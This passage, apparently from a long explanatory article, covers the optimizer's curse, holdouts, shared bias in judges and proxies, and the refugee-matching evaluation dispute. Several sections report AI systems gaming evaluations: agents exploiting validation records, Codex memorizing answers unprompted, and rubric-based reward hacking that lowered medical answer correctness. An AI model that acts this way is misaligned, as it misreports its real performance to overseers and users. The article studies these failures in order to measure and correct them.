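| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The optimism does not simply add up from round to round, because once the loop has accepted a lucky version, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted at that stage were 5.2 points too high, about half the excess that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh items. The inflated score may also keep out some real improvements.

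A deliberate threshold seems an obvious improvement. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, s the standard deviation of true effects and e the standard error of a measured gain. If the errors are independent and everything is normal, the expected true effect of a change is positive only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e²/s².

With μ = −2 points, s = 3 and e = 6, the loop should accept a candidate only if its measured gain is more than 8 points. Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, calibrated on earlier runs. They also tried ordinary significance tests and a rule that chooses a candidate on half of the items and confirms it on the other half.

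None of these rules reliably beat keeping every measured gain. With 16 items, the calibrated rule averaged 2.1 points lower in held-out accuracy and the confirmation rule 1.6 points lower, both within the margin of error. Significance tests were clearly worse on TREC, where they lost 7 to 12 points because they rejected real improvements along with false ones. Using more selection items raised the smaller model's held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points but had no clear effect on mathematics problems.

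The reported score would still be biased even with a better acceptance rule. To get an unbiased score, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on items never used for selection. Using 64 such items took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget, removed the average bias, and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is sampling noise. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 20% of the items, reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 500 items.

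### A correction for adaptive benchmarking

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after a search over prompts or programs. It uses a separate pool of items and works as follows:

1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Give each candidate a weight based on its score in the first part.
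4. Average the candidates' held-out scores using these weights.
5. Repeat for other random splits and average the results.

The confidence interval comes from randomly reweighting the items, without repeating the search. It accounts for each item's effect on both the held-out scores and the weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the interval has the right coverage in large samples and can cover several systems and search budgets at once. In their experiments, reporting the winner's score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat its default.

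The proof needs weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it does not cover picking the highest-scoring candidate, a rule with the same kink at a tie that makes the bootstrap fail. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two candidates that score 0.8 and 0.6 then get weights of 55% and 45%. The estimate is about 0.71, which is the value of choosing between them almost at random, but someone who will deploy the better candidate needs the value of that candidate alone. A setting that puts more weight on the higher score brings the estimate closer to that value, but makes the large-sample theory less reliable near a tie.

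SIREN also does not make a holdout valid again once the search has used it, because SIREN needs fresh items. An analyst who has fresh items and wants to evaluate only the chosen candidate can score it on all of them without a correction.

### Whether short descriptions prevent overfitting

Bertran and colleagues argue that research agents overfit little because good strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. Their agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, made up to several hundred attempts at each of eight machine-learning tasks and received the validation score after each one. Validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight tasks.

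They then tested the explanation directly. Whenever the agent found a better model, another instance summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh instance received this summary and the training data, but no code or validation results. It matched the original model's validation performance to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty summary, the fresh instance reached only the level of the first attempt. Agents told only whether each attempt was an improvement did as well as those that saw full scores.

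A further test supported the explanation. The researchers gave agents access to the validation records and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh instances with 128-token summaries reproduced none of those 38 results, but reproduced 58 of the other 64.

The studies used very different amounts of selection data, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the result for a loop whose accuracy was overstated by 13 to 20 points.

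| Search | Data that guided it | Gap between selection and held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, small set | 16 items | 13 to 20 points |
| Hu and Tang, large set | 256 items | 1 to 5 points |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 6 models | 4 points |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | 5,000 to 50,000 items | 0 to 1.9 points |

For an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points with 16 items, 3.1 with 256 and 0.7 with 5,000. Hu and Tang's loop tried 80 sets of instructions per run, so identifying one takes less than seven bits, but a short description does not remove this noise. Even if all 80 sets had been fixed in advance, the counting formula would allow an error of up to 50 points with 16 items, but only 2.8 with 5,000. A simple strategy can therefore badly overfit a small holdout, so the two sets of results are compatible.

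The studies of agents that could read the evaluation data are harder to reconcile. Bertran and colleagues gave agents that access and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Codex memorized answers without that instruction, but Claude Code did not under the same conditions. How often an agent goes beyond simple strategies may therefore depend on the agent as well as its instructions, so results from one model are weak evidence about another.

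Reproducing a result from a short summary is a useful check when someone suspects that an agent has exploited its validation data, but it is a poor substitute for a third, untouched part of the data. With 5,000 items and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formal guarantee for a 32-token summary is only ±19 points, and it applies to the reproduced model rather than the original. A single evaluation on 5,000 untouched items has a 95% margin of at most 1.4 points, and it applies to the model that the organisation will use.

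## Errors that both parts of the data share

A fresh holdout removes optimism that comes from luck, because luck differs between parts of the data, but it cannot remove shared bias, an error that is the same in every part. Suppose an organisation measures outcomes with a questionnaire that overstates the benefit of some policies. Those policies look too good in the first half of the data, so the organisation is more likely to choose one of them, and the questionnaire overstates its benefit by the same amount in the holdout.

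### How much optimism splitting leaves

A policy's estimate in one part of the data is the sum of its true value, its bias and its noise. The noise is new in each part and has standard deviation s. The bias is the same in all parts, and varies between policies with standard deviation t. Suppose all the policies are equally good, the biases average zero, and both kinds of error are normal and independent. As before, m is the average highest of as many standard normal draws as there are policies. The remaining optimism follows in three steps:

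1. In the first part, the estimates vary between policies with standard deviation √(t² + s²), so the winner's estimate is too high by m√(t² + s²) on average.
2. Bias makes up a share t²/(t² + s²) of the variance of these errors. With normal errors, it makes up the same share of the winner's average error.
3. In the holdout, the winner's noise averages zero, but its bias has not changed.

Multiplying the winner's error by the share that is bias gives

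remaining optimism = m t² / √(t² + s²).

This restates the earlier formula for correlated halves, ρms. If shared sites or repeated visits cause the correlation, an analyst can remove it by splitting the data differently, but no split removes a bias that affects every record.

In the ten-policy example, m is 1.54 and s is 0.071 in each half. If t is 0.05, the optimism is 0.044 with a half split, 0.053 with ten-fold cross-fitting, and 0.109 when the organisation chooses and evaluates on all the data. The table shows how these figures change with more people.

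| People per policy | Optimism, no split | Optimism, split into halves | Standard error of the holdout estimate | Chance of a significant gain in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.026 | 0.141 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.109 | 0.044 | 0.071 | 13% |
| 1,600 | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 45% |
| 6,400 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 85% |

More data make the split estimate worse because they remove the noise from the choice of policy. In a small sample, the winner is mostly a lucky policy, and the holdout corrects for that luck, but in a large sample it is mostly the policy with the largest bias. The split estimate's optimism therefore rises towards mt, or 0.077, and the estimate without a split falls towards the same figure. The standard error also keeps shrinking, so with 6,400 people per policy, the holdout shows a significant gain from a useless policy in about 85% of experiments, instead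 of the intended 2.5%.

Shared bias also causes regret that more data cannot remove. If a measure is biased toward the worse of two policies by more than the true gap between them, a larger sample makes the wrong choice more likely.

### A model with the wrong shape

Model-based evaluation can create shared bias even when the outcomes are accurate and the old policy assigned actions at random. Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this with two constructions. In the simpler one, the action is a dose between 0 and 1, and the historical doses are random and spread evenly over that range. The data are unlimited and free of noise. When the outcome peaks at dose 0.9, it rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at the peak, then falls to 0 at dose 1.

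The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. Its least-squares slope is the average of dose × outcome divided by the average of dose²:

(1.9/6) / (1/3) = 0.95.

The fitted line never decreases, so the analyst chooses dose 1 and predicts an outcome of 0.95. The true outcome at that dose is 0, while a dose of 0.9 would have given an outcome of 1.

The model's mean squared error is only 0.0325, and about four fifths of that comes from the top tenth of doses. Splitting the data changes nothing, because each part contains the same pattern and yields the same line. A separate evaluation model therefore also predicts 0.95.

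Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unusual for an outcome to collapse after a tiny change in dose. They argue that the same problem arises more naturally with many features and actions, because a simple model can then be wrong in many regions that contain little data. Even if the average prediction error is zero, a policy that picks the highest predictions will favour regions where the predictions are too high.

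### A correct model that still misleads

A more flexible model avoids imposing the wrong shape but needs regularization, which also causes bias. In the second construction, each person has one feature x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and is randomly assigned action A or B, with nearly everyone receiving B. The outcome is bx plus noise, with b positive, so the action makes no difference and every policy has a value of zero.

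The analyst's model lets the slope on x depend on the action. It predicts cx for people who receive A and (c + d)x for people who receive B, plus a constant for B that turns out to be about zero. The model is correct, because setting c = b and d = 0 reproduces the truth. But almost all the records come from B, so the data determine only the sum c + d.

Ridge regression chooses among coefficients that fit equally well by penalizing the sum of their squares. The true coefficients have a sum of b². Setting both c and d to b/2 fits the records from B just as well and gives a sum of only b²/2, so the fitted coefficients both end up close to b/2.

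The model now predicts bx under B and bx/2 under A. For people with negative x, A appears to halve their loss, so the learned policy gives them A and gives everyone else B. The prediction is too high by b|x|/2 for half the population, and |x| averages 0.80. The optimism is therefore about 0.80 × b/2 × 1/2 = 0.2b, or exactly

b / (2√(2π)).

Fitting the evaluation model on an independent sample gives nearly the same result, because the penalty divides b the same way in both samples.

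The size of the effect depends on how rare action A is and how strong the penalty is. Solving the ridge equations for large samples with b = 1 gives these figures, where the penalty is the number that multiplies the sum of squared coefficients before it is added to the mean squared error:

| Share of people who received A | Penalty | Optimism | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.0045 |
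| 1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.0011 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0130 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |

Unlike the error of the straight line, this one disappears if the share of people who receive A stays fixed while the data grow and the penalty shrinks. To prevent this, Bastani and colleagues make A rarer in their proof as the data set grows, although the number of people who receive A still increases. Their construction shows that the error can persist when an action is rare for the amount of data available, but it does not show that regularized models fail in every large sample.

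### Why the usual checks miss these errors

Bastani and colleagues surveyed papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 and found 55 that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement on historical data. All but two used model-based evaluation. To defend their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability and seven its calibration. The survey covers one journal, but the three defences are common elsewhere.

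Accuracy is averaged over the logged actions, but the learned policy may take actions that rarely appear in the log. In the ridge example where 1% of people receive A, the error adds 0.0045 to a mean squared error that is at least 1 because of noise. Nobody would notice this increase on a held-out test set, even though the policy gives A to half the population.

**Stability** means that the estimate changes little when the analyst refits the model on other samples. Refitting reveals noise but not a shared bias, which by definition is the same in every sample, as with the straight line's error of 0.95.

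**Calibration** means that among records with similar predictions, the average prediction matches the average outcome. Checking calibration also uses the logged actions, but it can catch a large error if the groups are narrow enough. For the straight line, the tenth of records with the highest predictions has an average prediction of 0.90 and an average outcome of 0.50, a gap that a calibration plot would show. If the peak moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the averages become 0.95 and 0.91, which looks acceptable, but the optimism increases to 0.995.

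A more relevant check compares predictions with outcomes only where the logged action agrees with the new policy, but there may be too few such records. With 10,000 records in the ridge example, about 50 people with negative x received A. The IPW estimate averages zero, the correct value, with a standard error of about 0.10. Its 95% interval extends 0.20 to either side, so it usually includes the model's estimate of 0.18, which varies by only about 0.01 from sample to sample.

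Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data", where there are enough records to fit a model that looks reliable but too few to test the policy without a model. They argue against model-based evaluation altogether, and they found the same problem in a simulation of refugee matching with more realistic data.

### Unrecorded reasons for past decisions

In both constructions, the old policy chose actions at random. Most logs come from policies that did not, and such a log may omit a confounder, a factor that influenced both the action and the outcome, such as the customers' eagerness to buy in the shop example. If it does, the omission distorts the comparison between actions in the same way in every part of the log.

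*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) measured this distortion using 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, the researchers ignored the randomized control group and tried to recover the ad's effect by comparing people who had seen the ad with people who were eligible but had not seen it. These two groups differ from the start because Facebook's system selects ads partly by predicting who will respond. To adjust for this, the researchers used double machine learning, the cross-fitted method of Chernozhukov and colleagues, with about 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 features of each user.

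| Outcome | Median increase, randomized experiment | Median increase, cross-fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% |

Cross-fitting prevented the auxiliary models from overfitting, but it could not supply information missing from the data. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad, but it does not usually keep the details that determined the winner.

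Errors in these estimates lead to an optimizer's curse when an advertiser uses the estimates to choose between campaigns, because the bias varies from one campaign to another. The curse doesn't arise here because the campaigns were fixed in advance. The method did better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. An advertiser who ranked campaigns by these estimates would probably favour those aimed at people it had already dealt with too often.

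### A proxy outcome

Even a randomized experiment is biased if it measures the wrong outcome. A proxy outcome may respond to a policy more than the outcome it stands in for, and the difference is the same in every part of the data.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model trained to answer medical questions. During training, another model scored its answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Three AI judges from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges favoured the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they assessed overall quality without them.

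The rubrics explain much of the contradiction. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors and unwanted content. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Testing the model on new questions with the same kind of rubrics would have confirmed the apparent gain. The ratings without rubrics also came from AI judges instead of doctors, so they may have their own errors, but they show that two reasonable measures can lead to opposite decisions.

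### The same judge for choosing and scoring

People who use an AI model to judge answers often use the same model to select the best system and to report how good it is. Scoring the selected system on new questions then changes the random error but not the error from the judge's biases.

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings to reorder and then score the results of each of 60 search systems from a research competition. The ratings came from UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model how relevant a document is to a query. UMBRELA had agreed well with human assessors on the original systems. After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's ratings, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human ratings.

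UMBRELA also became less reliable at ranking systems. It disagreed with the human assessors about which of two systems was better for 8% of the original pairs and 18% of the reordered ones. Reordering did improve the results according to the human ratings, so UMBRELA was useful for reordering them but not for measuring the improvement. Because the researchers used the same UMBRELA ratings for both steps, some of the inflation may be random error that fresh ratings would remove.

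Mahmoud and colleagues used separate questions for training and testing, but the two sets still shared a bias. When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, provided the training scores, its scores on the test questions kept rising while those of a three-judge panel levelled off. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, so the problem was smaller but remained.

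Selecting from more candidates increases the effect of a judge's errors, since m grows with the number of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score from a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. As selection becomes stronger, true quality can rise and then fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

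A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings across 5,000 prompts. When the judge picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which do not help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly instead of scoring each one separately raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

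### When a second measure helps

An obvious remedy is to choose with one model or judge and evaluate with another. The earlier derivation shows when this works. Let u be the standard deviation of the second measure's biases across policies, and r the correlation between the two measures' biases. An analyst who chooses with the first measure and evaluates with the second on a holdout is left with

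remaining optimism = m r t u / √(t² + s²).

If the biases are unrelated, r is zero and so is the optimism. If they are perfectly correlated and equally large, the second measure removes none of the optimism. The benefit therefore depends on whether the second model tends to overrate the same policies as the first, not on whether it is different or more accurate.

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the judges' biases across the ten policies had the same correlation, with t and u both 0.05, changing judges would reduce the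 remaining optimism from 0.044 to 0.025. The paper measured the correlation between errors on individual pairs, so the correlation for whole policies could be higher or lower.

Adding more judges of the same kind has a limit. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ ).

The effective number is 1.4 for the three judges, and adding similar judges could never raise it above 1/0.56 = 1.8. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. Combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the effective number to 3.8. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the original three.

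Other studies suggest that switching to another company's model is not enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistakes.

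Using a judge with a different design may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and decision models were correlated, even though the two kinds of judge are built differently. It could not determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria or something else. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested models that normally sort search results and found that each tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. Two of the three families also rated each other second, well above the third family, whose models generate explicit reasoning.

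An analyst can't estimate r by checking whether two judges agree, since they also agree when both are wrong in the same way. The analyst also needs some cases where the right answer is known.

### Known action probabilities

The most direct remedy for errors caused by a model or by confounding is to record the probability of each action when the system takes it. IPW and the doubly robust estimator are then unbiased on a holdout, as shown earlier, if the recorded probabilities are accurate and the old policy sometimes took the new policy's actions.

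The remedy has to be in place before anyone collects the data. Gordon and colleagues think an advertising platform is unlikely to store everything needed to reconstruct billions of auctions, and conclude that randomized experiments remain necessary. Known assignment probabilities also don't correct a flawed outcome measure. If the organisation assigned the ten policies at random but measured results with the biased questionnaire, the remaining optimism would still be 0.044.

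### A subsample with trusted outcomes

A flawed measure is easier to correct if the analyst can obtain the true outcome, or a much better measurement of it, for some cases. Suppose a judge gives a chosen policy an average score of 0.80 on 5,000 held-out outputs. Experts then rate a further 200 outputs from the same policy, chosen at random, as acceptable or not. On these 200, the judge accepts 7% that the experts reject and rejects 1% that they accept, so its average is 0.06 too high. The corrected estimate is

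0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.020. Using the 200 expert ratings alone would give 0.031, so the judge is still useful as long as it disagrees with the experts only occasionally. The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, because the experts' ratings measure that bias. It assumes that the experts are right and that their subsample represents all the cases of interest.

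The second assumption often fails, for example when raters skip sensitive material. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) combine AI and human ratings to allow for this. One model predicts the human rating partly from the AI rating, and another reweights the human ratings to match the target group of raters and outputs. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough, whereas simpler corrections gave misleading intervals when the human ratings were not a random sample. But the method still assumes that sampled raters would, on average, rate the same content as people in the target group with the same recorded characteristics would.

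The experts should rate outputs from the policy that the analyst chose. The bias differs between policies, so a correction measured on another policy may be wrong. For this reason, Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model separately. As with any holdout, the analyst should not use the trusted ratings to choose the policy.

### Bounds when nothing better is available

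If the log lacks reliable probabilities and nobody can run an experiment, an analyst can still calculate how much a hidden confounder could change the answer. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a number Γ to limit how far the true odds of an action may differ from the odds estimated from the recorded features. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding.

Suppose 100 people received the new policy's action with an estimated probability of 0.5, and 60 of them had a good outcome. The plain estimate is 60%. If Γ is 1.5, each person's true probability could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so each weight could be from 1.67 to 2.5. Giving the good outcomes the smallest weight and the bad ones the largest gives a lower bound of 100/(100 + 100) = 50%. The reverse gives an upper bound of 150/(150 + 67) = 69%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink to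 a point as the data grow.

Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over an existing one, such as treating nobody. Their method recommends a change only if it would help under every degree of confounding that Γ allows. Hormone therapy after menopause is their example of the danger of confounding. An observational study found 40% to 50% fewer cases of coronary heart disease among women who took hormones. In a parallel randomized trial, the rate of heart disease among treated women rose so much that the investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

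*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) applied bounds of this kind to data from the same research programme, using blood pressure as a proxy for heart disease. With a Γ of only 1.22, which allows a probability estimated at 50% to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the bounds included an effect of zero for nearly everyone. A cautious analyst would therefore not have recommended treatment based on the observational data.

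The bounds hold only if Γ is large enough, and an analyst cannot determine the right value from the log alone. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses a randomized trial to calculate a lower bound on the strength of confounding in observational data. An analyst can use this lower bound to detect that a chosen Γ is too small, but not to confirm that it is large enough.

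## The dispute over matching refugees to cities

Governments and resettlement agencies decide where newly arrived refugees live, and the place affects whether they find work. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed assigning refugees to the places where a model predicts the best employment, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. They estimated that this would raise employment by about 41% in the United States and 73% in Switzerland. In 2021, Narges Ahani and colleagues reported gains for a US resettlement agency using a similar method. Bastani and colleagues put the gains across the two studies at 22% to 75%.

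Both teams calculated these gains with model-based evaluation, so nobody had observed them. In 2026, Bastani and colleagues challenged the method, members of the original team replied with new estimates, and a randomized trial followed.

### How the gains were calculated

Each location has a fixed number of places. Within those limits, the algorithm assigns each person to one location so that total predicted employment is as high as possible. If all the places will be filled anyway, it cannot send more people to cities with strong labour markets, so it can raise the total only if some people benefit more than others from a particular city.

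Suppose two refugees have these chances of finding work, and each city has one place:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| First refugee | 50% | 30% |
| Second refugee | 40% | 35% |

Sending the first refugee to A and the second to B yields 0.85 jobs on average, and the reverse yields 0.70. Going to B instead of A would lower the first refugee's chance of finding a job by 20 percentage points, and the second's by only 5. If both chances fell by 20 points, the two assignments would be equally good.

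For the United States, Bansak and colleagues had records of 33,782 working-age refugees from one agency. Their calculation had five steps:

1. For each location, fit a separate model to the refugees who had gone there. They used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees.
2. For 919 later arrivals who could be sent anywhere, predict the chance of having a job after 90 days at every location.
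3. Combine the predictions for each family into the chance that at least one member finds work. Two adults with chances of 30% and 40% have a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%.
4. Find the assignment with the highest average of these family chances, with as many families at each location as in reality.
5. Compare the predicted employment rate under this assignment with the actual rate.

The predicted rate was 48% and the actual rate was 34%. For 888 asylum seekers in Switzerland, the same approach predicted that 26% would be employed at the end of their third calendar year, compared with an actual rate of 15%.

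The procedure used the same predictions to assign the 919 refugees to cities and to calculate the 48%. It therefore did not separate the choice from the evaluation, although it resembles sample splitting in that the refugees were not in the training data. The refugees' own outcomes were used only to calculate the 34%. If the model for one city overestimated young men's employment, for example, the algorithm would tend to send young men there and count the error as extra employment.

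Ahani and colleagues also evaluated the assignment with the same model that had chosen it. As a check, they refitted the model on many resampled versions of the training data and evaluated the same assignment with each refitted model. The estimated gains stayed positive and varied little, which they took as a sign of robustness.

Bansak and colleagues noted in 2018 that they had not tested the algorithm on new placements, and they called for a randomized trial.

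### A simulation in which no assignment can help

The refugee studies followed common practice. For the survey of *Management Science* described earlier, Bastani and colleagues used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111 papers, which they read in full. Of the 53 that used model-based evaluation, 35 chose and evaluated the policy with the same model, and only four fitted an evaluation model on separate data. Nine reported a confidence interval for the gain, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey selected papers whose abstracts suggested an estimated improvement, so it describes how researchers support such claims but doesn't measure how many are wrong.

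Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the US data to test what gain the method would estimate when no gain was possible. They drew refugees' characteristics from the published frequencies and placed people at random in 43 locations. A person's chance of employment was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. Moving from one location to another therefore changed everyone's chance by the same amount, as in the example where both refugees lose 20 points, so no assignment that filled all the places could change expected employment.

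They trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 others, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The algorithm and evaluation method from the 2018 study produced an estimated gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

The three types of model they tried behaved differently, both when they evaluated their own assignments and in the resampling check that Ahani and colleagues had used:

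| Model | Evaluated by the same model | Evaluated by models refitted on resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a penalty (LASSO) | Moderate false gain | False gain at least as large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate false gain | Most of the false gain disappeared |
| Boosted trees | Very large false gain | Smaller, but still large |

Bastani and colleagues attribute the logistic model's result to its incorrect functional form, which causes the same error each time the model is refitted. Suppose, for example, that moving from city A to city B raises one person's chance of work from 10% to 20% and another's from 50% to 60%. A logistic model that gives the city a single effect on the log-odds might instead predict chances of 16% and 63% in B. The second person then appears to gain 7 points more than the first, so the algorithm gives that person the place in B, even though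 the first would benefit just as much.

The boosted trees were unstable, so more of their error was noise. Refitting on resampled data changes some of that noise but repeats part of it, because the resampled data sets share most of their records with the original. Bastani and colleagues did not report a simulation with an evaluation model fitted on entirely separate data, so their result does not show how much of the 60% a proper split would have removed.

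They also warn against ranking the models by these results, because logistic regression and honest forests had larger biases in other versions of the simulation. The simulation shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain when there is none, so a large estimate is weak evidence of a real gain. It does not prove that the assignments proposed in 2018 and 2021 were ineffective.

### Why an unbiased check is so noisy

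IPW avoids the model's errors, but with so many locations, few refugees were actually sent where the algorithm would have sent them.

The loss of precision is easy to calculate if past placement was random and the algorithm sends each location the same share of refugees as before. A location that receives a share p of all refugees has an IPW weight of 1/p for each match, so it contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average of 1/q used earlier to predict the effective sample size. With 43 locations, that average is 43, however unequal their shares, so 1,000 refugees provide an effective sample of only about 23.

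At an employment rate of 34%, the standard error of the IPW estimate is about

√( (43 × 0.34 − 0.34²) / 1,000 ) = 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. A false gain of 60% is about 20 points, so an IPW estimate from one such test group could not reliably distinguish it from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 36,000 test cases, more than the whole training set.

This is the "medium data" problem mentioned earlier. When there is very little data, the models are visibly unstable and few people would trust them, and when there is enough data, IPW is precise and can settle the question. The problem arises in between, in a range that depends on the number of actions as well as the number of records. With two locations instead of 43, the same 1,000 refugees would give a standard error of 2.4 points.

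### The reply with real placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in May with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), which gives IPW and doubly robust estimates for real US refugees. They kept the models, predictions and assignments from 2018 but pooled four quarterly test groups, which had an actual employment rate of 33.7%.

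They also analysed a second data set, their partner agency's placements during 2016, which had a baseline of 34.2%. They used new models, Bayesian additive regression trees, and tried assigning everyone at once as well as assigning cases as they arrived, without knowing who would come next. In some analyses they also pooled all locations that received less than 1% of refugees. The algorithm then treats these locations as one, and each person assigned to the pool goes to one of them at random.

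The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. All estimates use each location's share of past placements as its assignment probability.

| Data and assignment | Model-based | Doubly robust | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| 2018 models, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
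| Second data set, all at once | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Second data set, all at once, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| Second data set, as cases arrive | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| Second data set, as cases arrive, pooled | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive the original results. Across all their analyses, including some with estimated assignment probabilities and a variant of the doubly robust estimator, they report 30 estimates that do not rely on the model alone. All 30 are positive, and 23 have intervals entirely above zero. The estimates are not independent, however, because they reuse the same records, and both data sets include refugees who arrived in 2016.

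### What the intervals can exclude

The doubly robust estimate is the model-based estimate plus a correction, so the difference between them measures the optimism. For the 2018 models, it is 13.2 − 9.6 = 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −10.4 to 17.7. The data are therefore compatible with no optimism, but also with optimism larger than the entire reported gain. With small locations pooled, the difference is −2.1 points, with an interval from −15.2 to 11.1. This interval narrowly excludes the possibility that the whole 12.5-point gain is false.

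The estimates also appear in a pattern that shows how noisy they are. With pooling, the doubly robust estimate of the gain for the 2018 models rises by 5 points, although pooling restricts the algorithm and should reduce the gain slightly, as the model predicts. In the second data set, placing people as they arrive appears to do better than placing everyone at once with full information, although it should do no better.

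The intervals may even be too narrow. The agency placed families together, but the variance formula treats each person's placement as independent. If relatives tend to have similar outcomes, the true uncertainty is larger. The formula also relies on people whose actual and recommended locations match, and small locations have hardly any. A location that receives 1% of 3,000 refugees has 30 places, and on average only 0.3 of the 30 people recommended for it would actually have gone there. When nobody matches, the doubly robust estimate has no correction for that location and relies on the model. Pooling reduces this problem, which is a reason to give the pooled results more weight.

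All these estimates also assume that past placement did not depend on unrecorded characteristics that affect employment. Bansak and colleagues base this assumption on checks of the data and conversations with the agency. It is plausible because placement officers chose locations before refugees arrived and without interviewing them, and the data include the characteristics the officers could see.

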